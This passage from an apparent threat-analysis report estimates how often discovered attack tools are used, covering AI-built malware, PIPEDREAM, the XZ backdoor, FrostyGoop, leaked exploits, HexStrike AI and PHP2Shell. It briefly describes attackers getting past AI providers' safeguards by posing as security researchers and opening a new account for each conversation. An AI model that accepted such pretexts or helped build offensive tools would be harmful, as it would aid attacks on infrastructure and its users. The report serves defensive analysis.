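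Talos rated the operator who took data from 54 servers as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable intruder. So an analyst reading someone's prompts should probably give more weight to signs that the person knows how to run an attack than to the quality of the code.

### Why the published cases give no base rate

None of these companies has published enough data to calculate how often people who build attack tools with AI go on to use them. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, a selection that favours attacks with victims over abandoned scripts. Companies also recognise some accounts because they belong to groups already known for attacks, as OpenAI did with UTA0388. A developer who has never attacked anyone is harder to recognise, so the published cases over-represent tools already in use.

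The totals that companies do release leave out what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but these include networks running scams and influence operations. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals, and none is devoted to building malware. That more likely reflects OpenAI's choice of cases than a sudden end to requests for help building malware.

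Anthropic has come closest to publishing the total needed to calculate how often AI-built attack tools reach a victim. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, but the number of those tools that reached a victim is missing. Suppose a company published eight of 560 such cases, and six of the eight had victims. The published rate would be 75%. The true rate would be about 1% if no other account led to an attack, and about 50% if half of the others did.

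Counting accounts can also distort a rate much as counting files does, because ScopeCreep's developer used a new account for each conversation.

Closing an account, like exposing a tool, changes the outcome an analyst wants to measure. The user may abandon the tool, finish it by hand or move to another model, and the company usually can't tell which. If 30 of 100 developers would have attacked someone and account closures stopped 20 of them, a follow-up would find that only 10% attacked anyone. An analyst who applied that 10% to developers no company had noticed would underestimate their rate of attack by a factor of three, even if the two groups were otherwise alike.

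## Earlier sabotage tools and backdoors found before known use

Older finds can show more about what happens to such tools, because victims, makers and governments have had years to come forward. PIPEDREAM, COSMICENERGY, the XZ Utils backdoor, Bootkitty and FrostyGoop became public between 2022 and 2024, and none is known to be AI-built. PIPEDREAM, COSMICENERGY and FrostyGoop target industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations and heating plants.

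### Code for a course and for an exercise

Someone uploaded Bootkitty to VirusTotal in November 2024 as a file called bootkit.efi. On 27 November, ESET (2024) announced that it was the first UEFI bootkit for Linux, meaning malware that starts before the operating system and can interfere with it. Bootkitty targeted only a few versions of Ubuntu, a popular type of Linux, and ESET thought it was a proof of concept because of leftover traces in the code.

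Five days later ESET published the makers' explanation on its research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2024). They were students in a Korean cybersecurity training programme, and a few samples had got out before a planned conference talk. As with PromptLock, the makers themselves confirmed ESET's first assessment. Students and academics usually want credit for their work, so if nobody claims a tool within a few months of the publicity, that is mild evidence against an academic origin.

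An attack with this code is much less likely given that students wrote it. The chance of an attack with another bootkit falls less, because attackers can also learn from published research. *BOOTKITTY*, a 2025 paper from the computing association USENIX, describes a tool of the same name that bypasses security features in Windows and Android as well as Linux.

COSMICENERGY is malware designed to disrupt power grids, and nobody has claimed responsibility for it. According to The Record's *New Russia-linked malware can physically harm power grids, Mandiant reports*, a user with a Russian internet address uploaded it to VirusTotal in December 2021. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described it 17 months later. The malware resembled Industroyer, which Russia had used against Ukraine's energy infrastructure, but a comment in the code mentioned "Solar Polygon", a project of the Russian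 telecoms company Rostelecom to train security specialists.

Mandiant thought that Rostelecom's security business or an associate might have built the malware to recreate real attacks for an exercise. The CyberWire quotes Mandiant as suggesting either a 2021 exercise with Russia's energy ministry or a 2022 one for an economic forum in St Petersburg. The upload date fits the 2021 exercise better, though the developers could have been preparing early for the 2022 one. Mandiant also thought someone else might have reused code from the training project, with or without permission, according to Computing's *Russia-linked CosmicEnergy malware could disrupt energy grids*. The comment is evidence of where some of the code came from, but it doesn't identify who assembled the file.

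The malware's abilities don't show what it was built for either. SecurityWeek says it cannot collect the network addresses and passwords it needs, so its operator has to get them first. An instructor who had set up a practice network would already have them, but so would an attacker who had spent months inside a power company's network. Mandiant had seen no attacks with COSMICENERGY, and none seems to have become public by early December 2026. The malware was probably written for training.

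### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor was clearly meant for real use. XZ Utils is a set of file compression programs included in nearly every Linux system. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, warned on a public mailing list that the two newest versions contained a backdoor. While testing the speed of a database, he had noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long, and he traced the delay to XZ. Anyone who held a particular secret key could have run commands on an affected server without a password.

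The project's history is the strongest evidence of intent. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work since 2021 and gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, and Jia Tan and other accounts then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new code. Few people would keep up a disguise for more than two years out of curiosity. A red team is also unlikely, since nobody could have authorised a test on everyone who uses Linux.

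Freund recognised the code as a backdoor from the start, and distributors withdrew the affected versions within days. The backdoor had mostly reached test editions and frequently updated editions of Linux, which relatively few companies use on their servers. New editions of Fedora and Ubuntu, two of the most popular types of Linux, were due in April, so the backdoor could have spread much further if Freund had found it a month or two later.

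Discovery stopped this tool because the backdoor was useful only while it stayed on people's machines, and installing a clean version of XZ removes it. Jia Tan also lost the trust that had made the plan possible. But nobody can rule out that the key's owner entered some developers' computers in the five weeks before Freund's warning, and a careful intruder would have left few traces. As of early December 2026, neither any such victim nor the identity of the person or group behind the account seems to have become public.

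### FrostyGoop and the heating in Lviv

FrostyGoop also looked like test code at first. In April 2024, analysts at Dragos, an industrial security company, found several of its files while sorting suspicious samples. The malware sends commands in Modbus, a 1979 protocol that industrial devices still use to exchange readings and settings. It can read or overwrite the values stored in a device. Antivirus products did not flag the files. One configuration file was named "task_test.json", and Dragos judged, with low confidence, that someone had made FrostyGoop for testing (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*).

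Dragos changed its assessment after Ukraine's security service shared details of an attack on a heating company in Lviv, and concluded that the attackers had used FrostyGoop. On the night of 22–23 January 2024, about three months before Dragos found the tool, the attackers replaced the software on heating controllers with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on. They then sent Modbus commands that made the controllers report false measurements, and customers lost their heating in sub-zero temperatures. The attackers may have entered through a router in April 2023, and they took login details that November and December.

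Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In* traced the configuration file and the malware to VirusTotal uploads on 10 October 2023, 104 days before the attack. If someone had recognised the files that autumn, the malware would have been found before the outage. In April 2024, the analysts who had the files knew of no victim only because they had not yet heard from the people who had investigated the attack. VoidLink's victims came to light in much the same way.

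The link between FrostyGoop and Lviv is less certain than the attack itself. Kraevskaya reported at the time, in *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, that the heating company blamed hackers on 23 January, while the mayor more cautiously cited a "suspicion of external interference". Ukraine's security service later confirmed the attack to The Record, but its statement quoted in *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* does not mention FrostyGoop.

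Dragos connected FrostyGoop to the Lviv outage partly through the equipment. The heating company used ENCO controllers, and the configuration file contained the address of an ENCO device. However, Unit 42 found that this device was in Romania and that the file contained only commands to read data, so those commands cannot have caused the outage. Graham and colleagues do not mention recovering a copy of FrostyGoop from the heating company. There may have been none to recover, because the attackers sent their commands from their own machines. A different Modbus program could have sent the same commands.

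Still, the shared equipment would be an unlikely coincidence. Unit 42 counted more than a million Modbus devices exposed to the internet but found only 32 addresses with exposed ENCO devices, all in Romania or Ukraine. FrostyGoop could have been aimed at any Modbus device, but its only known configuration file pointed to an ENCO device. In an August summary, Dragos (2024) wrote that the attackers had "likely used" FrostyGoop, which fits the evidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) lists the attack as a use of FrostyGoop, but the catalogue draws on published reports, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

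Some specialists also dispute how serious the outage was. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, from a company that sells industrial security equipment, summarises objections from SCADASEC, a discussion group for people who protect such systems. SCADASEC doubted that ENCO devices controlled the heating at all. It also said the outage affected 324 heating units and ended within 13 hours, whereas Dragos reported that it affected more than 600 apartment buildings and lasted almost two days.

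Local news reports from the time partly reconcile these figures. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) gave the city council's count of 324 heating points, of which 175 were already working again on 23 January. One heating point may serve more than one building, so both counts could be right. UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored to almost all*, apparently published the next morning, quoted the council as saying that all the houses had heating again and 98% had hot water. Full recovery therefore probably took longer than 13 hours, but most residents had heating again well within two days.

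FrostyGoop may have been in use even if the Lviv attackers used a different program. Dragos has moderate confidence that someone had already targeted ENCO controllers exposed to the internet with it. Reading data from a heating controller without the owner's permission would count as deployment, even if it did no harm. An analyst can therefore be somewhat more confident that FrostyGoop had been deployed by April 2024 than that it caused the outage.

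### Did disclosure stop PIPEDREAM?

On 13 April 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners published *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, an advisory warning of a toolkit that could take control of several common types of industrial controller. Dragos called it PIPEDREAM and Mandiant called it INCONTROLLER. According to the advisory, the toolkit could find controllers on a network, change their settings or crash them, and was automated enough for less skilled operators to do the work of experts. The agencies did not name a state or a victim, or say how the toolkit was found.

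Dragos' *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* stated with high confidence that nobody had yet used the toolkit "for destructive effects", but did not rule out that someone had used it to explore a network. The resources put into the toolkit were evidence of intent. Jimmy Wylie, a Dragos researcher, told S&P Global (2022) that its developers had invested substantially in it and would not have needed anything so sophisticated to demand a ransom. Stronger evidence came in early 2023, when Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said that the attackers had been targeting around a dozen American electricity and gas sites.

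Lee told a Senate committee that an undisclosed third party had identified the malware and brought it to Dragos. Knowing where that party found it would help show how close an attack was. A copy from inside a gas plant's network would mean the attackers were already in place, while a copy from a developer's computer could mean an attack was still months away.

In the same testimony, *Addressing Cybersecurity Risks to the Critical Parts of the United States’ Energy Infrastructure*, Lee (2023) called the disclosure one of the most significant successes of public-private cooperation in cybersecurity. He said the partners had reported PIPEDREAM before anyone used it and had given defenders more time. This is a weaker claim than saying the disclosure stopped an attack. More than four and a half years after the warning, no attack with PIPEDREAM seems to have become public. The owner may have given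 up because of the disclosure, or may have been keeping the toolkit for a crisis all along.

Disclosure probably mattered, because energy companies learned what to look for and the toolkit's owner lost the advantage of surprise. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven weeks earlier, and The Deep Dive's *Russian Hackers Almost Took The US Electrical Grid Down* describes the attackers as linked to Russia. If that is right, they may have had a use for the toolkit that spring.

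But in the briefing that The Deep Dive reports, Lee also said that "they weren't ready to pull the trigger". He may have meant that the attackers were still preparing, in which case disclosure might have interrupted them, or that their government had not decided to attack, in which case there was no attack to stop. Neither reading fits well with an attack only days away, though Lee called the episode "the closest we’ve ever been" to American infrastructure going offline. Dragos helped expose PIPEDREAM and sells protection against such malware, so it had an interest in making the danger sound close.

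Disclosure also did less damage to PIPEDREAM than Freund's warning did to the XZ backdoor. PIPEDREAM mostly relies on the normal functions of industrial equipment, and Lee told the senators that operators could not simply patch the problem. They have to monitor traffic inside their industrial networks, and IT World Canada reported that Dragos's review of 2022 had found problems with that monitoring. PIPEDREAM's owner could therefore have altered the toolkit and tried it on a poorly monitored company. If the owner never did, there was probably some reason besides the disclosure.

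Governments seem to keep such tools in reserve. Mark Graham of Dragos described the attraction in CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*, saying that if you suddenly need to act, "you've got the capability to do it on a shelf somewhere". In July 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter told a House subcommittee that attackers had so far refrained from the most dangerous kinds of infrastructure attack, though they "no doubt possess the capability". *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025) gives no direct evidence about anyone's plans, but the restraint it describes is what one would expect if states were saving their best tools.

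Russia may have used such a reserve in Poland. Truesec's *Detecting Russian Threats to Critical Energy Infrastructure* argues that the Russian group DragonFly stayed out of the attacks on Ukraine's grid because its main job was to be ready to strike NATO countries, and that the December 2025 attack on Polish energy companies showed Russia had activated it. Truesec is a security company with no access to DragonFly's orders, and its argument is about a group of people, not PIPEDREAM. But if it is right, several years without an attack are weak evidence that a capability has been abandoned.

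The long silence is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations, because it is likely under both. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing no attack by now if disclosure made the owner give up, and an 80% chance if the owner was waiting for a major crisis. An analyst who started out thinking the explanations equally likely would then put the probability of the disclosure explanation at only 54%. An attack may also have happened without being recognised, since a sabotage tool can destroy the evidence that would identify it. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that investigators of the Polish attack could recover no data from one damaged controller and had to test hypotheses because they lacked logs.

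On balance, the evidence supports Lee's claim that disclosure gave defenders time, but not the stronger claim that it stopped PIPEDREAM. The owner may have been holding the toolkit in reserve, which would explain why it wasn't used at least as well as disclosure does. Both explanations could be true if disclosure made a reserve weapon less useful. A newer version built to avoid the published detection methods would show that the owner had not given up, while evidence that intruders abandoned the dozen sites soon after the warning would suggest that the owner had.

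### Four outcomes, but no rate

| Case | How it came to light | First assessment | Known by early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDREAM | An undisclosed third party, early 2022 | A state's tool, not yet used for destruction | No public attack; reason unknown | Never known to be used |
| XZ Utils backdoor | An engineer investigated slow logins, March 2024 | A deliberate backdoor | No known victim; author unidentified | Stopped by discovery |
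| COSMICENERGY | Uploaded December 2021, reported May 2023 | Possibly made for a Russian exercise | No known attack; origin unproved | Probably research or training code |
| Bootkitty | Uploaded and reported November 2024 | A proof of concept | Students made it | Research or training code |
| FrostyGoop | Found among suspicious samples, April 2024 | Made for testing (low confidence) | Linked to the Lviv attack of January 2024 | Probably already used |

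Attackers had probably already used one of the five tools, but 20% is not a base rate, because five other cases could give any figure from 0% to 100%. These cases are well known because each was dangerous, unusual or the first of its kind, and together they illustrate different outcomes.

Attackers had probably used FrostyGoop before Dragos found it. Excluding it leaves four tools, none of which has a known victim. These four are not a random sample, but even if they were, zero out of four would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%. PIPEDREAM is also right-censored, so a single later report of an attack would change its row in the table.

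However, one case is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. Dragos thought FrostyGoop was for testing, and ESET thought Bootkitty was a proof of concept. An outsider could not have known at the time of discovery that only one of these assessments would hold up. A forecast limited to whether attackers will use a tool omits the possibility that they have already used it.

Defenders also need to respond differently to each outcome. If a tool may already be in use, companies need to search old records, which in Lviv would have meant going back at least nine months. If its owner may be holding it for a crisis, defenders need to keep watching for it for years, especially when relations between states worsen. For something like the XZ backdoor, the urgent job is to remove the affected version from every machine. Research code gives less reason to worry about its makers, but defenders should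 still learn to detect it because someone else could copy it.

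## How soon leaked or published tools were used

The date a tool's code becomes public gives a starting point for measuring how soon somebody copies it. The tools in the best-known leaks already had users, so the delays after those leaks measure how quickly new people took up a tool, not how soon an unused tool is first used on a victim.

### From leak to reuse

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code and working zero-day exploits. By 7 July criminals had added one of the exploits, which targeted Adobe's Flash Player, to exploit kits. These kits are rented programs that attack the browsers of people who visit a web page. Adobe released a patch on 8 July. That week ESET also saw APT28, the Russian group that later used LAMEHUG, use the same exploit in attacks.

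Mirai was malware that took over cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. On 21 October, 21 days later, attackers used devices infected with Mirai to overwhelm Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States could not reach Twitter or Netflix. The attack on Dyn was the first famous one after the release, but newcomers had probably used the code in attacks before then. Three days before the Dyn attack, the telecoms company Level 3 had reported that the number of infected devices it knew of had more than doubled since the release.

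On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unknown, published hacking tools that most specialists attribute to America's National Security Agency. The tools included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, struck 28 days later, on 12 May. NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release. Here too, less conspicuous attackers were faster. The security company Proofpoint found that a campaign to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers had used EternalBlue since at least 2 May, and possibly since 24 April.

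Outsiders can also have a tool before it leaks. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of some of the same American tools since March 2016, more than a year before the April release.

Criminals sometimes leak ransomware's source code and sometimes its builder, a program that produces a finished copy with the user's own settings. Babuk's builder appeared on VirusTotal in late June 2021, and within days somebody was using it to demand about $200 from each victim. Babuk's source code appeared on a Russian-language forum in early September. Cisco Talos noticed a newcomer using a Babuk variant on 12 October, though that person may have made it with the builder rather than the source code. SentinelLABS later found code from the Babuk leak in ten ransomware families that attack VMware servers, which run many virtual computers on one machine.

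The builder for LockBit 3.0 leaked on 21 September 2022, apparently through an angry developer. A gang called Bl00dy was using it about a week later. By August 2023 the security company Kaspersky had collected 396 LockBit samples and attributed 312 of them to the leaked builder. Some newcomers used more than one leaked tool. The Buhti gang, for example, attacked Windows computers with ransomware derived from LockBit and Linux computers with a version of Babuk.

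| Leak | Made public | Early reuse by newcomers | Delay | Later reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | 5 July 2015 | Exploit kits, 7 July | 2 days | Espionage groups, the same month |
| Mirai source code | 30 September 2016 | Dyn attack, 21 October; smaller attacks probably earlier | 21 days or less | About 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers' routers, 27 November (58 days) |
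| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | Cryptocurrency mining, by 2 May | 18 days or less | WannaCry (28 days), NotPetya (74 days) |
| Babuk builder | Late June 2021 | Small ransom demands, late June | A few days | Possibly the October 2021 campaign |
| Babuk source code | Early September 2021 | Variant seen on 12 October | About 6 weeks | Rook (2021), RTM Locker for Linux and RA Group (2023) |
| LockBit 3.0 builder | 21 September 2022 | Bl00dy, by 28 September | About a week | Buhti (2023), Brain Cipher (2024) |

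All the delays in the table are under two months, but the table includes only leaks where somebody reused the tool. Leaked tools that nobody reused have no delay to measure, and leaving them out makes leaks look more uniformly dangerous than they are.

### What share of leaked tools anyone reused

The Hacking Team and Shadow Brokers leaks each contained many tools, so they can help show how typical the famous ones were. The estimates below are rough because they count only publicly known reuse.

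The Hacking Team files exposed six previously unknown flaws that Adobe and Microsoft patched in July 2015: three in Flash, two in Windows and one in Internet Explorer. Outsiders clearly reused the exploits for at least three of the six, two in Flash and one in Windows. Far fewer people seem to have reused the company's main product, its spying software for computers and phones. The Callisto Group, a team of spies, sent targets a component of it in early 2016. Kaspersky reported in 2020 that another group had adapted Hacking Team's code for hiding in a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Kaspersky had found the adapted code on only two victims' computers.

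Microsoft's response to the Shadow Brokers' April release named twelve exploits. At least four of them, or a third, reappeared in malware that spread in the wild. All four attacked Windows file sharing. Only two of the twelve, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, are known for their part in very destructive attacks, and NotPetya used both. The release also contained many backdoors, scanners and supporting programs. Few of these are publicly known to have been reused, so the share for the whole collection is probably well below a third.

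When a set of hacking tools leaks, analysts should therefore expect outsiders to use some of them, possibly within days, but should not expect every tool to become another EternalBlue. The true shares of tools reused could be higher, because a careful espionage group can reuse a leaked tool for years without any security company noticing, and investigators who do find the tool may blame its original owner.

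### Why some tools spread so quickly

How soon a leaked tool is used depends a great deal on whether it comes ready to run. EternalBlue came with software for operating it, and the LockBit builder did not require its user to write any code. Babuk allows a rough comparison: somebody used its builder within days, while the first known variant after its source code leaked took about six weeks to appear. One ransomware family can't prove that builders always spread faster, but the difference is expected because somebody has to compile and adapt source code before using it.

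Reuse also depends on how many vulnerable machines remain. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, a month before the exploit's release, yet WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers. Mirai tried factory-set passwords that people had never changed, so it didn't need an unknown flaw. Hacking Team's Flash exploit was public for three days before a patch existed, and Flash was on a huge number of computers.

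A tool spreads faster still when attackers already have a way to make money from it. Exploit kits had paying customers before the Hacking Team leak, and ransomware gangs knew how to collect payments in cryptocurrency, so they only had to add a new exploit to an existing business. The firmware code, by contrast, was hard to install and suited long-term spying on a few people, which may explain why it has few known victims and why they appeared so late. Attackers don't always need a profit motive, though. NotPetya's purpose was sabotage, and the American and British governments blamed Russia's military for it.

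### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI's developer published it in the summer of 2025 as a free framework that lets an AI model operate common security-testing tools. On 2 September 2025 Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment, and that some claimed to have succeeded. These claims were anonymous, and some came from people with something to sell, so they are better evidence of interest than of attacks.

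The next known user was APT31, a Chinese espionage group. In its February 2026 report on activity in the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that APT31 had told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike. APT31 had Gemini analyse several kinds of test results against specific targets in the United States. Google disabled APT31's assets.

It is uncertain whether this was only a trial. APT31 had already deployed the tool if it ran the tests on those organisations' systems without permission, but not if it only asked for a plan or supplied invented results. Google wrote that the activity blurred the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance, and did not report a break-in.

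The attack on a Japanese technology firm that Google reported in May 2026 is clearer evidence that attackers used such tools. The suspected Chinese group had connected HexStrike to a memory system that stored findings about the target, so that the AI agent could choose its next tool itself. The group also used Strix, which looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the combination could search for weaknesses with little human supervision, but did not say that the attackers got in.

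Roughly nine months passed between the framework's release and the first report of its use against victims described by type. The real delay was shorter, because Google dated its report but not the attack, and it could be as short as a few weeks if any of the forum users told the truth. An analyst who read the February report could reasonably have forecast that a state-backed group would use HexStrike on a real company within six months, and the forecast would have come true within three. A forecast that APT31 itself would do so remains unresolved, because Google does not say that APT31 was the group in the Japanese case.

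The first publicly documented attack took longer to appear for HexStrike than for the leaked exploits in the table, even though HexStrike was free and worked. One likely reason is that HexStrike automates tools attackers already had, whereas a zero-day exploit gives them new access. Another is that its use is harder to recognise, because a victim would see ordinary scanning tools at work and might never learn that an AI agent had chosen them.

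### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, word leaked of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, but the working exploits stayed private. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them, and that the security company Calif built working exploits in 2026 with help from AI. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) dates the discovery to August and credits Calif and Google's cloud security company Wiz, with help from an OpenAI project. The two accounts are consistent if August was when the researchers established that old bugs were dangerous.

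The PHP Foundation, which maintains the programming language, planned to publish patches on 21 October, after giving the largest web hosts time to protect themselves. On 20 October someone revealed some of the confidential details on the forum Hacker News. Public bodies in France, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches.

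The first known PHP2Shell attack attempt came on 17 October, three days before the leak, and hit one of Amazon's honeypots. These are decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. Whittaker suggests that the attacker had either stolen details or found the flaws independently. Amazon inferred that the attacker was genuine from the use of a commercial anonymity service. That is plausible but not conclusive, because security researchers use such services too.

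Other companies' decoys recorded their first attempts later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates its first attempt to 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patch. In GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), the earliest related activity is from 08:36 UTC on 21 October. Anyone who relied on GreyNoise alone would have dated the first attempt about four days too late. The published delays for older leaks must have the same problem, because they measure the time until somebody noticed an attempt.

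After the patches came out, attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied. Poireault quotes the head of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, as saying the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. Amazon's researchers warned that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaws. But on 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attempt had worked yet, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) The accounts differ mostly because Amazon was counting attempts and the officials were counting break-ins.

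SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote at the start of the second week that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. The security companies Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits but had not released them.

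#### The victims behind the headline

On 26 October the security company Dream reported that a Chinese-speaking group had taken control of 25 systems made by Palo Alto Networks, 24 of them firewalls and one a server for managing firewalls. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks confirmed the findings on 29 October, according to Faisal (2026) in *Palo Alto Patches Fragnesia Kernel Bug That Let Hackers Root Its Firewalls*. Jones (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that the attackers had help from AI.

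These attackers needed a second flaw, called Fragnesia, in addition to PHP2Shell. The new PHP flaws got them into a firewall through its management page, and Fragnesia, which a researcher had disclosed five months earlier, in May, then gave them complete control. Every firewall known to have been compromised had a management page open to the whole internet, which Palo Alto Networks advises against. The company said that only about 0.02% of its customers' devices were exposed in this way and affected.

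If the group began after the leak, it reached its victims within six days. But the date of Dream's report doesn't establish when the break-ins started, and the attempt on 17 October shows that somebody had useful information before the leak. The group might not have used any information from Hacker News.

Ordinary websites fared much better than the firewalls. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 30 October more than 22.6 million systems on the internet were potentially vulnerable, but no site running WordPress, which is written in PHP, had been compromised.

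#### Emergency or overreaction?

When Palo Alto Networks patched the second flaw in late November, 25 servers were still all that were known to have been compromised in that campaign (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*). No wave of successful attacks on ordinary websites seems to have become public by early December. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

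Whittaker says the feared wave of attacks did not come because the largest hosts had patched early and the flaws were hard to exploit. It would help to know which reason mattered more, since successful prevention would make a justified alarm look exaggerated, as in Grabo's Cuban example.

Decoys meant to be vulnerable are not patched, so early patching can't explain why attackers failed against them. GreyNoise's records up to 28 October show 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses but only two successes, both from one address on the last day. The difficulty of the exploit must therefore explain much of the failure in the first week. GreyNoise doesn't say how many of the attempts reached a vulnerable decoy, so the success rate against those decoys can't be calculated. OffSeq's decoys could not be broken into, so they measured only attackers' interest.

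It would be unfair to call the reaction mass hysteria, because at least one capable group had a working exploit within days, and on 21 October a website's owner could not know whether a hundred others had one too. Closing a site for a few hours was a precaution that caused little disruption for a university, though it caused more for the Japanese banks that Constantin says also went offline. Forecasts of an immediate mass attack still turned out to be wrong. There were millions of vulnerable machines and obvious ways to profit from them, but most attackers lacked working code, which was the first of the conditions that sped up the use of the older leaks.

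That could still change. PHP's maintainers are not issuing official patches for version 8.1 or earlier, so some servers will stay vulnerable for years unless their owners upgrade. If someone publishes a reliable exploit, the situation will be more like April 2017, when a patch against EternalBlue was available but many people had not installed it.

### Why a private find is different

A leak gives a tool more potential users, while researchers who find a tool and keep its code private may stop the only person who would have used it. In a hypothetical example, a tool's owner has a 50% chance of using it against someone within a year. If researchers find it, tell the makers of the affected software and share ways to detect it, the chance falls to 20%. If the tool leaks instead and 1,000 strangers download it, each might have only a 0.5% chance of attacking someone with it. If they decide independently,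 there is still a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will.

The skill of the strangers who get a leaked or published tool matters less than whether the flaw it exploits has been patched. One competent person can repackage the tool for everyone else, but a patch reduces the number of possible victims for everyone who uses the tool. The patch for Google's zero-day would have limited the damage even if the exploit had leaked a month later.

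A leak can also hurt the original owner. Hacking Team had to ask its customers to stop using its software because defenders could now study it. The total number of attacks rises only if new users add more attacks than the owner stops making, which very probably happened with Mirai and LockBit.

A file on VirusTotal falls between the two, because paying customers can download it. Someone put the Babuk builder there, security researchers drew attention to it, and an attacker was using it within days. The attacker may have got it somewhere else, but researchers who announce such a file can't assume that they are the only people who have it. The fingerprints that Check Point published for VoidLink help defenders search for it without giving anyone the source code. The two-day and one-week delays in the table would therefore be a poor guide to how soon VoidLink might be used, unless others visited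 the developer's exposed directory before Check Point found it.

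## How often and how fast known exploits are used

The famous leaks are too few to give a reliable rate of use. Software flaws are far more numerous. Researchers can list every flaw published in a year, including the thousands that nobody attacks, and check which ones attackers exploited.

### How researchers keep count

The CVE programme, which MITRE runs, gives publicly disclosed flaws numbers such as CVE-2026-1731 so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used a database with 418,263 CVE records.

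Researchers usually look for public exploit code in Exploit-DB (an archive), GitHub (a general site for sharing code), and Metasploit (a toolkit of ready-to-run exploits for security testers).

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. US federal agencies must fix the flaws on it. The list had fewer than 1,800 entries in November 2026, or about 0.4% of the CVE records. Some companies keep longer lists of the same kind.

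The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw a daily score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that someone will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. The model considers the flaw's age, the software's maker, online mentions, public exploit code and many other factors. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST, the international association of security teams that publishes the scores, does not share the data or the model, so outsiders can check the forecasts but not how the model reached them. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presented the original version, which forecast exploitation within a year of disclosure. The developers later shortened the period because companies plan their patching about a month ahead.

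### What share of flaws attackers exploit

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) tracked 75,807 flaws for up to six years and recorded when exploit code for each one appeared in Exploit-DB or Metasploit. On its survival curve, only about 4.1% of flaws had public exploit code within a year. Among flaws that ever had public exploit code, the median wait was two days, but the mean was 91 because a few exploits appeared very late. Whether anyone published an exploit depended heavily on the type of flaw and only slightly on its severity score.

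*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) summarises the same research as showing that 75% of flaws have an exploit within 28 days. That figure can be true only of the small minority of flaws that ever had an exploit.

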